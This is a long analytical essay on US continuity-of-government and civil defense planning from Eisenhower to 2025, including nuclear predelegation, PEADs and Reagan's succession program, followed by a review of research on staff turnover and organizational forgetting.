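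Harold Brown, the defense secretary, fought to keep civil defense at the Pentagon. He and his deputy, Charles Duncan, sent four letters to the White House budget office. Duncan predicted that the plan would "submerge civil defense in an agency with a natural disaster focus". He also objected to a compromise under which the Pentagon would guide and defend a program it no longer ran. These concerns were reasonable, but the Pentagon was badly placed to raise them because a House panel had called civil defense "the orphan in the Department of Defense" two years earlier. Carter moved the program anyway and had the defense secretary and the National Security Council oversee it.

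The change was slow. Carter's plan took legal effect in September 1978, but FEMA did not open until April 1, 1979, under an acting director. The three main agencies joined it only in July. Finding a permanent director and office space took months. Yoshpe was researching his history at the time, and for a while he found it "virtually impossible to talk to key people" or look at their documents. State officials with questions about evacuation plans may have had the same trouble.

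Duncan's prediction is difficult to test from FEMA's first years. Congress voted $100 million for civil defense in fiscal 1980, the lowest amount since the program began after adjusting for inflation. But the House Appropriations Committee explained that neither Congress nor the administration had shown enough support for a larger program. Those doubts about civil defense were older than FEMA and would probably have led to the same budget if the Pentagon had still run the program. Yoshpe thought it was too early to judge the new agency.

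The line between war and natural disasters was also less sharp than Duncan implied. Roberts (2014) points out in *The Lessons of Civil Defense Federalism for the Homeland Security Era* that civil defense agencies had been responding to floods, fires and hurricanes all along. They also trained volunteers and organized state and local associations, so some of their work was useful even though the nuclear attack never came.

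FEMA became part of the new Department of Homeland Security in 2003, after the September 11 attacks had made terrorism the government's main concern. In 2014, Roberts described a criticism of homeland security that was nearly the opposite of Duncan's, which was that its procedures put terrorism first and gave little attention to preparing for fires and floods.

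## Continuity-of-government plans from Eisenhower to the present

While the civil defense agencies planned for the public's survival, a much smaller group of officials, working mostly in secret, planned how the government would carry on if an attack destroyed Washington. A secret plan can easily remain in place after everyone who understands it has left, because new officials can't ask about something they have never heard of. Enough is now public about four of these arrangements to compare them.

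| Arrangement | Who knew of it | Who reviewed it | What new presidents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to emergency administrators, 1958 and 1959 | The people appointed and a few officials | Apparently nobody, until Kennedy's staff learned of them in 1961 | Kennedy ended it |
| Advance authority to use nuclear weapons, from the mid-1950s | The president, a few advisers and the top commanders | Presidents, defense secretaries and the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Kennedy kept it, and Johnson approved it and later narrowed it |
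| Presidential emergency action documents (PEADs), from 1956 | The White House and the departments, but apparently not Congress | Departments and government lawyers, at intervals | Later administrations revised the set and added to it |
| Reagan's succession program, from 1982 | A small circle, until a television report in 1991 | A committee under the vice president, and later outside investigators | Bush and Clinton replaced its directives, and the government scaled it back |

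### Eisenhower's emergency administrators

A few weeks after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, Eisenhower asked Frank Stanton, the president of CBS, to run a federal communications agency if the country came under nuclear attack. Stanton had no experience in government, but he agreed. In a 2004 Fox News report, he recalled being "surprised and startled by the breadth of the assignment".

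Eisenhower put the arrangement in writing on March 6, 1958. In his letters, he told the recipients to take office immediately in a national emergency and to keep their status secret until then. He promised a salary without naming the amount and gave few details of the work. George Baker, a Harvard Business School professor, would run transportation, and Aksel Nielsen, a title company president who often fished with Eisenhower, would run housing. Theodore Koop, a CBS vice president, would head a censorship agency with a civilian staff of 40. Andrew Goodpaster, Eisenhower's staff secretary, later explained that the president wanted capable people to reinforce whatever was left of the government.

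Sources disagree about how many people received letters. CONELRAD's *President Eisenhower Designated Private Citizens to Take Control of the Government* (2004), a press release from a website about Cold War culture, lists nine letters from that day in March: six to private citizens, two to Cabinet secretaries and one to the chairman of the Federal Reserve. History News Network's *ATOMIC SECRETS* (2006) counts ten letters from 1958 and 1959, and quotes a Kennedy aide who wrote of "ten private citizens". Both counts could be right if Eisenhower sent a tenth letter in 1959. In that case, the aide had the correct total but was wrong to call all ten private citizens, because at least three held public office.

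The letters had no expiration date, but the officials responsible for the arrangement soon changed. Gordon Gray was director of the Office of Defense Mobilization when the letters went out. Eisenhower (1958), in *Letter to Gordon Gray, Director of Defense Mobilization*, thanked him for his work that June, just before the merger that created OCDM, and Gray became national security adviser. OCDM met the appointees to discuss staff for their agencies in July 1960, more than two years after most of them had received their letters. This work had barely started when the administration ended. The resignations of Gray and Leo A. Hoegh, the head of OCDM, both took effect on January 20, 1961 (Eisenhower, 1960, *Letter Accepting Resignation of Leo A. Hoegh as Director*; Eisenhower, 1961, *Letter Accepting Resignation of Gordon Gray as Special Assistant to the President*).

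The government thus lost the two officials who probably knew the arrangement best, while Stanton and the other private citizens kept their jobs and their letters. Kennedy may not have known about the arrangement when he took office. Goodpaster had briefed him on emergency plans the day before the inauguration, but Goodpaster's *Memorandum for Record* (1961), which lists what he showed Kennedy, doesn't mention the letters. Goodpaster knew about them but may have left them out because he was explaining the documents that traveled with the president.

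In late May, Frederick Dutton, a presidential assistant, told the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, that the letters existed, and he reminded him in a memo on August 19. Kennedy had then been president for seven months, and East Germany had begun to build the Berlin Wall six days earlier. If the crisis had led to an attack, Eisenhower's appointees could have reported for duty with letters Eisenhower had signed, and Kennedy's officials might not have known who they were.

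Kennedy later relieved the group of its duties, presumably after Dutton's second memo, but he doesn't seem to have objected to the basic idea. According to Fox News, Frank Ellis, who directed emergency planning, mentioned in 1961 that Kennedy had designated people for emergency posts in communications, transportation and agriculture. It is unclear whether these were new people or some of Eisenhower's.

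### Advance authority to use nuclear weapons

Eisenhower also gave a few senior commanders permission to use nuclear weapons in defined emergencies, mainly if an attack came and they couldn't reach the president. Officials called this predelegation. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) traces the practice to the mid-1950s, when Eisenhower approved rules for defending American airspace. He signed a broader authorization in May 1957 and approved detailed instructions in late 1959.

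William Burr works at the National Security Archive, a private research institute at George Washington University that got many of these records declassified. One of them is a summary that Bundy wrote for President Johnson in September 1964. According to the Archive, commanders could act without consulting the president only against military targets high in the air or at sea, such as approaching bombers. In other cases they had to make every effort to reach the president or a successor first. If Soviet forces attacked American troops overseas and a commander could reach neither in time, the commander could strike those forces, but could not automatically attack Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack. The authority lasted only until the commander could communicate with the president again.

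Eisenhower reviewed the drafts himself and tightened their wording so that no commander would assume this authority by accident or because of bad information. At a meeting in June 1958, he insisted that only six or seven commanders read the instructions and that each certify he had shown them to nobody else. The secrecy also affected the people most likely to notice a mistake. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, points out that the authorizations were so sensitive that even the people who wrote top secret studies of weaknesses in military command were constrained from discussing them.

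Kennedy learned of the authority on January 19, 1961, when Goodpaster showed him the book of instructions and explained that it would keep an enemy from catching the country by surprise. They also discussed what would happen if an attack came during Kennedy's inauguration at the Capitol the next day. Kennedy left the authority in force without formally renewing it.

Kennedy paid more attention to whether he could give such an order himself. Records in the National Security Archive's *Bill Clinton-Boris Yeltsin Discussions of the Nuclear Football* (2018) show that in January 1962 he wanted to know what he should say to the Pentagon's war room and how the officers there would know the caller was the president. Bundy then warned the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, that a White House naval aide would hold random drills, because "occasional practice has become a necessity".

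Johnson had a much worse handover. Military aides carried Kennedy's emergency documents in a satchel later known as the football. According to *Presidents and the 'Nuclear Football'* (Burr, 2025), they sent a satchel to Johnson early in his vice presidency, and he had it returned. After Kennedy was assassinated on November 22, 1963, the warrant officer with the president's satchel went to the hospital room where Johnson was sitting. A military aide explained the satchel to him on the flight back to Washington, and he received fuller briefings later.

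In March 1964 the Joint Chiefs briefed Johnson on a revised version of the advance instructions. According to a military aide's notes of the meeting, power would be in McNamara's hands if commanders could reach neither the president nor the vice president. This misstated the presidential succession, because there was no vice president at the time and the speaker of the House was next in line by law. Burr thinks the participants had in mind the military chain of command, which runs from the president to the defense secretary. Even so, a surviving speaker and a defense secretary could both have believed they were in charge.

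Johnson approved the instructions on March 26, understanding them to be "basically the same" as those Eisenhower had approved and Kennedy had continued. During that year's election campaign, he publicly denied that commanders had any such authority. Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson didn't correct the record.

In October 1968, President Johnson's advisers recommended changing the plan for responding to an attack if the president died or disappeared. The plan called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, regardless of which had attacked, even if the attack was accidental or used only conventional weapons. The new instructions allowed a limited response against the country responsible, and a conventional response to a conventional attack. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, told Johnson that the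 old plan was "dangerous." The Joint Chiefs all supported the change, and Johnson approved it the next day.

The advance authority had owners throughout this period. The Joint Chiefs kept it current, the defense secretary reviewed it, and at least three presidents knew about it. Yet a provision that everyone at the 1968 meeting wanted to remove had lasted for years. One reason may be that presidents had less time to read the text than the people who summarized it. Bundy's 1964 account emphasizes the limits on commanders, and a president who read it could have missed the danger that Rostow described four years later. Inattention doesn't fully explain the delay, because officials had been exchanging papers on problems with the instructions since 1965.

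Johnson's staff apparently gave the new instructions to Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's incoming national security adviser. It isn't known whether Nixon changed them, and the government has not disclosed whether any advance authority exists today.

### The draft orders in the satchel

The satchel that Goodpaster showed Kennedy also held a book of draft orders, the first PEADs, ready for the president's signature. In 1956 Arthur Flemming, then the director of defense mobilization, had asked departments to start preparing them, and a nearly complete set existed by June 1958. They were part of Federal Emergency Plan D-Minus, a plan for running the country after an attack. One proclamation would have let the director of OCDM take over the work of any state government that was unable or unwilling to do it. Others provided for censorship, a form of martial law and the arrest of people considered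 dangerous.

A PEAD has no legal force until the president signs it, so it is safer to inherit than one of Eisenhower's letters, which he had already signed. But a draft can become useless if nobody maintains it. Kennedy broke up OCDM six months after Goodpaster's briefing, so a proclamation that gave emergency powers to OCDM's director then needed rewriting.

Departments revised the emergency documents slowly. In late 1976 they updated most of the drafts for a nuclear war to reflect new laws and changes in government organization. The new versions went to the White House budget office the following April and were still waiting for approval in August. According to the National Security Archive's *The Presidential "Football" From Eisenhower to George W. Bush* (2023), officials in declassified records called the emergency documents "badly out of date" and some of them "even illegal". When President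 Carter's staff tried to fix them, the first drafts were about twenty years old.

More is known about the reviews under George W. Bush. The Brennan Center's *New Documents Illuminate the President's Secret, Unchecked Emergency Powers* (2022) draws on more than 500 pages released by his presidential library, which withheld another 6,000. Senior officials began a full review of the presidential emergency action documents (PEADs) in 2004 and there were further reviews in 2006 and 2008. The officials apparently withdrew none of the documents and added eight, raising the total from 48 to 56. At least three of the new documents concerned a law that lets the president take control of communications during a war or the threat of one. A separate Brennan Center collection shows that there were still 56 PEADs in 2017, although their contents may have changed.

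The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel helped keep the documents up to date. In June 2008, according to an internal memo, the office was still revising one of them because of a recent Supreme Court opinion. The Brennan Center concludes that this must have been *Boumediene v. Bush*, in which the court had ruled earlier that month that prisoners at Guantanamo Bay could challenge their detention. If so, the document probably concerned suspending habeas corpus, the right to have a judge review whether one's detention is lawful.

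The PEADs lasted so long partly because presidents didn't have to do anything about them. William Gulley, a former director of the White House Military Office, wrote that most presidents had little interest in the satchel and seldom asked what had changed in it. Military aides carried it anyway and explained it to new presidents. Major John Kline briefed Ronald Reagan on emergency communications a few days before Reagan's inauguration and told him more about the satchel that November. The drafts also cost little to keep, and few people opposed them because they were secret.

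Adding an emergency power to such a collection is also easier than removing one. An official who proposes a new draft has to imagine a situation in which the president might need it, while an official who removes a draft accepts some responsibility if that situation ever occurs. This could explain why the Bush reviews added eight documents and apparently withdrew none, although the attacks of September 11, 2001, had also given the administration new emergencies to plan for.

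The Brennan Center objects that secrecy has preserved sweeping powers that Congress cannot examine. The executive branch must report even its most sensitive covert operations to some members of Congress, but no such rule covers PEADs. The records from the Bush reviews show no sign that officials consulted Congress. The Center supports a bill by Senator Ed Markey that would require disclosure.

There are good reasons to keep some of these documents from the public, because an attacker would benefit from knowing how the government meant to control its communications or where Congress would meet. But those reasons don't explain why the few members of Congress who are briefed on covert operations can't see the drafts. Review by the Office of Legal Counsel is a poor substitute for review by those members, because the office's job is to advise the executive branch. However, no PEAD has ever leaked,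 so outsiders can't tell how broad the powers in the current versions are. The detention and censorship powers that worry critics come mainly from documents of the 1950s and 1960s, and government lawyers may have narrowed them since.

Outsiders may learn even less about future reviews. Most of what they know about the PEADs comes from presidential libraries, and the same Office of Legal Counsel now holds that a departing president may treat such records as private property.

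### Carter's exercises and Reagan's program

When Carter's national security staff examined how the White House would handle a surprise nuclear attack, they found that the procedures they had inherited were "neglected, rusty, and out of date" (National Security Archive, 2024). A general on the Joint Staff told them that Kissinger had been very interested in nuclear plans, but Nixon had avoided the subject and Ford was "hardly enthusiastic". Pentagon officials were still responsible for the plans, but the president, who would have to use them, had stopped practicing.

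On October 6, 1977, Carter took part by telephone in a simulated missile attack, the first of these exercises to include a president. More than 20 people were on the line, and he complained that he couldn't take advice from people he didn't know. He also found the handbook of possible responses too complicated. Military planners had spent years guessing what a president would want in it, and they simplified it after the exercise.

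Another exercise, in May 1980, tested plans to move the president's potential successors out of Washington, with stand-ins playing the officials. In *Emergency Procedures for Presidential Succession*, Brzezinski (1980) passed on a report from FEMA's director, John Macy, who listed problems including unclear legal details of the succession, doubts about when to evacuate people, and problems with the helicopters. Carter had asked FEMA to brief at least the top five people in the line of succession. Macy replied that he and his staff already briefed every official in the line below the vice president shortly after they took office.

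Macy's routine would have briefed even officials who took office late, such as a Cabinet secretary appointed in an administration's third year. The transition exercises of 2017 and 2025 missed these officials. A briefing teaches less than an exercise, but Macy also planned at least two exercises a year.

Carter wanted a more ambitious system and ordered one about four months before he lost the 1980 election. The Office of the Historian's *Presidential Directive/NSC–58* (1980) reproduces his order of June 30, 1980, which set up a Joint Program Office under the defense secretary to develop the system with FEMA. The office would prepare budgets, plan tests and define who would run the finished system, duties much like those of a plan owner. The system was supposed to support at least five potential successors by 1984 and ten by the late 1980s.

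Reagan authorized a new National Program Office in a secret directive of September 14, 1982. The public learned about it nine years later from a CNN broadcast, which AP summarized in *Secret Agency Devises Plan for Post-Attack Government* (1991). If an attack killed or disabled all 17 officials in the line of succession, the plan provided for other people to take over, including some who held no elected office. These potential successors at one time included Howard Baker, a former White House chief of staff, and Richard Helms, a former CIA director. The office also built a network of bunkers and a communications system meant to withstand a nuclear attack.

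The 2004 Fox News report refers to a stronger version of the plan, published in *The Atlantic Monthly*, in which officials would set aside the legal line of succession and install a new president. Passing over a living successor would break the law, whereas a plan used only if all the legal successors were dead would fill a gap in it. Reagan's administration never asked Congress to approve the arrangement, so a surviving Cabinet secretary might have had good grounds to challenge whoever the program put in charge.

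The Black Vault's *National Program Office Project 908*, which quotes Wikipedia, describes a committee under Vice President George Bush as the program's only oversight. In 1987, the House Armed Services Committee and the Army began investigating irregularities in the program's contracts. Tom Golden, an employee who cooperated with them, became the subject of four investigations, which the House committee and the Army judged to be retaliation. CNN reported that the office had spent $8 billion on its support system and that officials still couldn't get it to work the winter before the broadcast.

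Congress was able to examine this program through the program's contracts and large budget. PEADs have neither, which may be partly why they have attracted less scrutiny.

Bush replaced Reagan's directive in April 1990, his second year as president, and issued another version in June 1992. He was unusually well prepared because he had worked on the program as vice president. The nuclear threat was receding. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *PDD-NSC-67 Enduring Constitutional Government and Continuity of Government Operations*, the government scaled back its continuity programs in the early 1990s, and the National Program Office reportedly closed in 1994. Closing it wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the Soviet Union no longer existed and the communications system did not work reliably.

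President Clinton replaced the 1992 policy in October 1998. His directive still covered the survival of constitutional government, but it put more emphasis on ordinary departments and on threats other than nuclear war. Each department had a year to complete a plan for continuing its essential work. Departments had to be able to start operating from another site within 12 hours and continue for up to 30 days. They also had to test their plans and budget for them. An NSC-led group handled overall policy, the White House Military Office coordinated operations, and FEMA chaired a group of departmental emergency coordinators.

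### September 11, 2001

The White House activated continuity plans during the September 11 attacks. Afterward, President George W. Bush kept 75 to 150 officials working in mountainside bunkers outside Washington, in case another attack hit the capital. Unlike Stanton and most of Eisenhower's other appointees, these officials already worked for the government.

Much of this was inherited from the Cold War. Goodpaster had told Kennedy about emergency sites outside Washington in 1961, and the May 1980 exercise was based on sending potential successors to different places. The presidential emergency action documents (PEADs) were also older than many of the officials who might have had to use them.

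The departments' plans were more recent. Clinton's directive had required the departments to prepare for terrorist attacks on Washington as well as nuclear war, and to finish their plans by October 1999. If they met that deadline, the plans were less than two years old at the time of the September 11 attacks. The government had kept the old sites but had spent the previous three years developing broader plans for the departments.

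The bunker staff seems to have been a new use of the old system. Most Cold War plans called for moving people when an attack was near, while Bush kept a substitute administration in place for a threat that might last for months. This took a lot of officials' time, but terrorists could strike without the hours or days of rising tension that planners had hoped would precede a nuclear war.

Some of the knowledge returned with people who had been out of the executive branch for years. Dick Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld had been key participants in Reagan's secret program while Cheney was a congressman and Rumsfeld ran a drug company. In 2001 Cheney was vice president and Rumsfeld was defense secretary. The National Program Office had closed, so it had no official part in preparing them for September 11, but both had experience from its program. No reorganization plan could have counted on their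 return. If Bush had lost the 2000 election, they would probably have been out of government during the attacks.

### Continuity policy since 2007

In 2007, Bush replaced Clinton's 1998 policy, which had divided leadership among the NSC, FEMA and the White House Military Office. The new *National Continuity Policy* created a single National Continuity Coordinator to coordinate how the government developed and carried out its continuity policies. Having one named coordinator made it easier to tell who had failed if the departments' plans didn't fit together. The policy also defined national essential functions, so that departments could work out which of their activities had to continue.

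President Obama issued the next version in July 2016. President Trump kept it throughout his first term and added an order in December 2020 on how departments should organize their continuity work. President Biden partly revoked that order on January 19, 2025, and signed a new National Continuity Policy the same day.

Presidents have usually replaced these policies late in their time in office:

| Date of new policy | President | Time in office |
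|---|---|---|
| June 1980 | Carter | Fourth year |
| September 1982 | Reagan | Second year |
| April 1990 | George H. W. Bush | Second year |
| June 1992 | George H. W. Bush | Fourth year |
| October 1998 | Clinton | Sixth year |
| 2007 | George W. Bush | Seventh year |
| July 2016 | Obama | Eighth year |
| January 19, 2025 | Biden | Last full day |

An administration that has spent six or seven years in office knows more about what works than a new one, which has more urgent things to do than rewrite a policy already in force. But the people who understand a policy written that late leave soon after finishing it. Obama's team had about six months to put its version into practice, and Biden's had one day. FEMA and the departments' continuity staff then have to keep the policy going under the next president, who may not have wanted it.

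FEMA's detailed rules of August 2024 were based on the 2016 policy, which Biden presumably replaced five months later. Departments could go on using the rules, but someone had to check whether they still matched current policy.

In March 2025 Trump ordered a review of his own 2020 order, an Obama order on emergency communications, and both of Biden's last-day measures. The White House's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* lists the four as policies to be modified "as appropriate". According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025), the aims were to modernize and simplify federal policy and help states and local governments prepare for incidents such as cyberattacks and severe weather. A new president has every right to order such a review, and a policy signed on his predecessor's last full day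 is an obvious one to examine.

According to BillTrack50's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*, the review of continuity policies was due within 180 days, which meant September 2025. The order relied on the national security adviser for such reviews, and Marco Rubio replaced Mike Waltz in that job well before the deadline. It is unclear whether the review led to a new continuity policy. If it didn't, Biden's remains in effect, because presidential directives don't lapse when a president leaves.

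## What studies of staff turnover have measured

Case histories can show how a plan lost its owner, but not how much worse the response was as a result, because nobody can rerun the emergency with the old staff in place. Researchers have come closer to measuring the harm from turnover in everyday work such as teaching, running federal programs and building aircraft. This work produces results all the time, so researchers can compare organizations that lost staff with similar ones that kept them.

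### Brazilian schools after a change of mayor

Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2022), in *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*, studied what happens to pupils in Brazil when a new party takes over the mayor's office. Municipalities run about two-thirds of the country's primary schools, and politicians appoint roughly 60 percent of the headmasters in them.

Akhtari and colleagues compare towns where the governing party barely won with towns where it barely lost, because the outcome of such close elections is almost a matter of chance. Comparing all towns that changed parties with all those that didn't would be misleading, since voters may throw out a mayor whose schools are already getting worse. In the 2018 version of the study, the close races came from a sample of 2,500 municipalities in the 2008 elections and 3,114 in 2012.

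A change of party raised the share of schools with a new headmaster by 28 percentage points and the share of teachers new to their school by about 11 points. Eleven months after the new mayors took office, fourth graders in towns where the party changed scored 0.08 standard deviations lower on a national exam, and eighth graders scored 0.05 lower. If scores follow a bell curve, the fourth-grade effect would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 47th. That is a small change for one child, but it is about a third the size of the gains from some of the most successful education programs.

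The best evidence that staff turnover caused the drop in test scores comes from schools in the same towns that the mayor didn't control. Their headmasters were no more likely to be replaced, and their fourth graders' scores didn't fall significantly. A local recession or crime wave would have affected both kinds of school. For eighth graders, the difference between the two kinds was inconclusive. Education spending didn't fall. The new headmasters had 1.8 years less experience on average and the new teaching staffs had fewer degrees, but these differences were too small to explain the whole drop. Staff in the affected schools also reported less training, fewer meetings and less collaboration, so some of the damage probably came from breaking up groups that had learned to work together.

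*Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services* (Gallegos 2023) reproduced the main results with only minor differences in the calculations. The disruption may begin before the new mayor arrives. *Turnover* (Toral 2024) argues that governments that have lost an election also reshuffle staff before they leave.

These findings apply best to places where politicians can replace the people who do the work. Akhtari and colleagues cite earlier research finding that a change in the mayor's party had no effect on crime rates in American cities. They think this fits their own results, because a change of party should do little harm if the staff stay. Some of the new Brazilian headmasters may also have received their jobs as political rewards, and replacing an official with someone equally qualified would presumably do less damage.

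### Appointees and career managers in Washington

After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, newspapers and public officials asked whether FEMA had responded badly because it had so many political appointees. In *Testing Pendleton's Premise*, Lewis (2007) looked for the same problem across the federal government. He took scores from the Program Assessment Rating Tool, a set of 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions that the Bush White House's budget office used to grade programs from 0 to 100. Half of the score depended on results, and the rest on purpose, planning and management. Lewis matched 614 programs to the 245 bureau chiefs who ran them.

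Lewis found that programs run by appointees scored five to six points lower than those run by career managers, after controlling for the programs' size, type and political origin. For a program near the bottom, that is the difference between the 5th and 10th percentiles.

Managers' earlier experience in the bureau and their time in the post helped explain the gap. Chiefs who had worked in the bureau before taking charge scored four to five points higher, and each additional ten months in the post was associated with another 2 to 2.5 points. The benefit of staying longer faded only after seven to ten years. Appointees tended to have more education and more business experience, but neither was related to the total score. A plan's owner needs much the same characteristics that Lewis found useful, since an official who has worked in the office for years is more likely to know what is in the safe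 and who attended the last exercise.

Lewis couldn't assign managers to programs at random, and appointees tended to run larger bureaus and more expensive programs. He controlled for these differences, but others could remain. Part of the apparent effect of tenure may also arise because good managers last longer than bad ones. The administration itself assigned the grades, and programs that began under Democratic presidents scored about 3.5 points lower, which suggests that politics influenced the grading. Lewis argues that an administration would be more likely to favor its own appointees, so the true gap could be larger than the one he measured.

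A later study, *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance* (Gallo and Lewis, 2012), covered more programs, 1,016 in all. It tried to deal with the unreliable grades by using a survey that asked federal executives how well the scores picked up real differences between programs in their agencies (Vanderbilt University, 2019). Programs run by appointees from the president's campaign or party scored lower than the rest, so an appointee's background seems to matter, as well as the fact of being an appointee.

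### A model of organizational forgetting

Economists who study how companies gain and lose experience often use this equation:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

K(t) is the organization's stock of useful knowledge in period t, and K(t−1) is its stock one period earlier. λ (lambda) is the share of the earlier knowledge that the organization retains, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). q(t) is what it newly learns during the period. Researchers studying factories usually measure q(t) by output, assuming that people learn by making things. When production stops, q(t) is zero and the stock shrinks by the same proportion every period.

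Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, estimated λ, the share of production experience retained from one period to the next, for Lockheed's L-1011 airliner. He used the hours of labor that went into each of 238 planes built between 1970 and 1984. The 112th plane took about a sixth as much labor as the first. If Lockheed had retained all its experience, later planes should have taken even less, but they took more as orders fell and Lockheed built far fewer planes a year. Benkard found that a strike in 1977, the speed of the production line and the prices of labor and materials couldn't account for the increase. A model with forgetting fit the data closely, especially once he allowed for experience with one version of the plane being only partly useful for another.

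Benkard estimated λ, the share of experience retained from one month to the next, at 0.96. At that rate, 61 percent of experience remains after a year without production, 38 percent after two years and 14 percent after four. The half-life is about 17 months. Two-thirds of the Trump team's participants in the January 2017 exercise had left within 38 months. Over the same period, an organization forgetting at Lockheed's rate would have lost almost four-fifths of its experience.

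This estimate comes from building airliners, and nobody has shown that an office with an emergency plan forgets at the same rate. But the numbers are useful for seeing how practice works in the model. Suppose an office's initial training gives it 100 units of knowledge, and each later exercise adds 25 units:

| Years after training | No practice | Just before the annual exercise | Just after the annual exercise |
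|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 61 | 86 |
| 2 | 38 | 53 | 78 |
| 4 | 14 | 45 | 70 |

After four years, the office that holds exercises knows at least three times as much as the one that doesn't. If it keeps holding them, its knowledge eventually varies between about 40 units just before each exercise and 65 just after. For the office to get back to 100 units every year, each exercise would have to teach about 39 units, or two-fifths of what the original training taught. A short annual discussion may therefore be well worth holding even if the office remains less prepared than it was at the start.

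The units measure experience rather than performance. In Benkard's preferred estimate, if Lockheed lost half its experience, it would need about 55 percent more labor per plane. After four idle years, it would need roughly 3.4 times as much labor per plane as before the break. Small errors in λ, the share of experience kept each month, also compound. A simpler version of Benkard's model gives 0.952 instead of 0.96, which cuts the share left after four years from 14 percent to 9 percent. Earlier studies of shipbuilding and service franchises found even faster forgetting.

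### Losing people and losing skills

Benkard's data can't show how much experience left with departing workers and how much the remaining workers forgot. Lockheed's union contract made the two especially hard to separate because it let employees claim better jobs by seniority when they opened up, and let senior workers take junior workers' jobs during layoffs. A single vacancy could change who did as many as ten jobs. Lockheed could therefore lose experience when workers changed jobs within the company, as a government office can in a reorganization.

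David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, used records of ambulance crews who responded to injuries in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005 to separate the effect of turnover from the fading of individual skills. Because the records identified individual paramedics, the researchers could estimate separate retention rates for the experience of people who stayed and people who left, and could count a newcomer's experience differently from a veteran's. Turnover contributed about twice as much to organizational forgetting as the fading of individual skills did.

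Better pay or working conditions may keep experienced people from leaving, while refresher training helps those who stay. Based on the ambulance figures, refresher training would address only about a third of the loss. Forgetting could account for more of the loss in an office with a rarely used plan, because its staff may go years without practicing. David and Brachet describe the earlier evidence on turnover as mixed, partly because most researchers had only company-wide data.

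*Physician Learning and Forgetting* measures how doctors in the American military health system perform after a break from practice. Combat deployments interrupt their ordinary work more or less at random. It reports that in the first two months after a surgeon returned, patients were 48 percent more likely to be readmitted to the hospital. The surgeons were back to their usual standard within six months. Surgeons can relearn by operating on ordinary patients, but an official who has forgotten a pandemic plan may have to relearn it during the pandemic, when the first two months matter most.

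### The federal staff cuts of 2025

The cuts that began when President Trump returned to office provide a much larger case for studying the effects of turnover. GAO found that nearly 378,000 employees left 22 major federal agencies during 2025. According to a GAO summary reproduced in beSpacific's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes*, the agencies also hired about 127,000 people, and their workforce shrank by more than 11 percent between December 2024 and January 2026.

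So far, researchers know more about how these changes affected morale than about how they affected the agencies' work. *Personnel Reform and the Federal Workforce* (Fenizia and Makridis, 2026) used quarterly Gallup surveys of about 20,000 workers of all kinds to compare federal employees with similar state and local employees, whom the changes didn't cover, before and after January 2025. In the second quarter of 2025, federal employees' job satisfaction was about 0.40 standard deviations lower than the comparison predicted, and their engagement with their work was 0.17 lower. Both remained low into early 2026. Burnout also rose. Job searches jumped, but only for a few months.

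Most of these effects appeared among Democrats and independents, while Republicans' answers changed little. Low morale could eventually make plans harder to maintain, but these surveys don't measure whether anyone missed a review or canceled an exercise.

GAO's *Recent Federal Workforce Changes at OPM* (2026) comes closer to measuring lost knowledge. Staff at the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, fell by 35 percent between December 2024 and March 2026, and the agency eliminated ten offices. Of the employees who left, 57 percent had served for at least 11 years, which GAO describes as a loss of institutional knowledge. The agency certainly lost knowledge, but the percentage alone doesn't show that it lost long-serving staff faster than newer staff. Across the whole government, Fenizia and Makridis found no meaningful change in the makeup of the workforce.

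The General Services Administration pushed out about half the staff who manage federal buildings, without first analyzing which skills it needed. Its client agencies then didn't know whom to contact and had to delay projects, according to Government Executive's *Severe staffing cuts at GSA are harming agencies across government, watchdog says* (2026). An out-of-date contact list would be more serious during an evacuation than during a lease renewal.

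The Pentagon eliminated about 78,000 civilian positions in 2025, roughly a tenth of the total. *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* (Air Force Times, 2026) reports GAO's finding that the department hadn't evaluated the effects on readiness or workload. Some of the positions may have been unnecessary, as the administration believed, but the department can't tell which without an evaluation.

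### When the records survive and the memory doesn't

Political scientists use the term institutional amnesia for a government's loss of knowledge that would help it make policy. Pollitt (2000) observed in *Institutional Amnesia* that many public institutions seemed to be losing their memories even though they could store and retrieve more data than ever. A contingency plan stored in a database still needs a person to own it.

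An essay on a London School of Economics blog argues that institutional memory consists largely of people's interpretations of the records. Officials combine the documents with their own recollections to explain why something was done and what it means now. The unexplained office labels in the 2016 pandemic playbook are a small example, since they probably meant little to anyone who hadn't worked at the NSC.

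The problem also occurs in countries where most officials stay when the government changes. Stark, Gajurel and colleagues compared the public services of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom in *Memory and Institutional Amnesia in Government*, and found that the services couldn't always recall or use what they had once known. ANZSOG's *Why government agencies forget* (2019), a summary of earlier research by Stark, gives four causes of institutional amnesia, including constant organizational churn and weak absorptive capacity. An agency with weak absorptive capacity has trouble taking in and using knowledge even when it is available, for example because staff have no time to read an after-action report.

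This research relies more on interviews and case studies than on measurements like those of Benkard or Akhtari and colleagues. It is better at explaining how officials fail to use a record than at estimating how often this happens.

### When turnover helps

Losing knowledge does less harm when that knowledge is wrong or out of date. David and Brachet argue that a company loses less when workers leave if a new technology has made their experience obsolete. The same could be true of a civil defense planner who knew all about evacuating cities ahead of bombers but had to plan for missiles. Forgetting the nuclear instructions that Johnson replaced in 1968 might also have been safer than remembering them.

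Stark (2024) asks how much amnesia is enough, and argues that governments sometimes benefit from a lack of memory. Dennis Grube, one of his co-authors on the three-country study, told an audience at CSaP, a science policy center at Cambridge, that memories "can constrain, as well as enable." An official who remembers that a proposal failed ten years ago may save colleagues time or stop them from trying something that would now work. Grube also said that researchers didn't yet really know what happens when a government's institutional memory changes.

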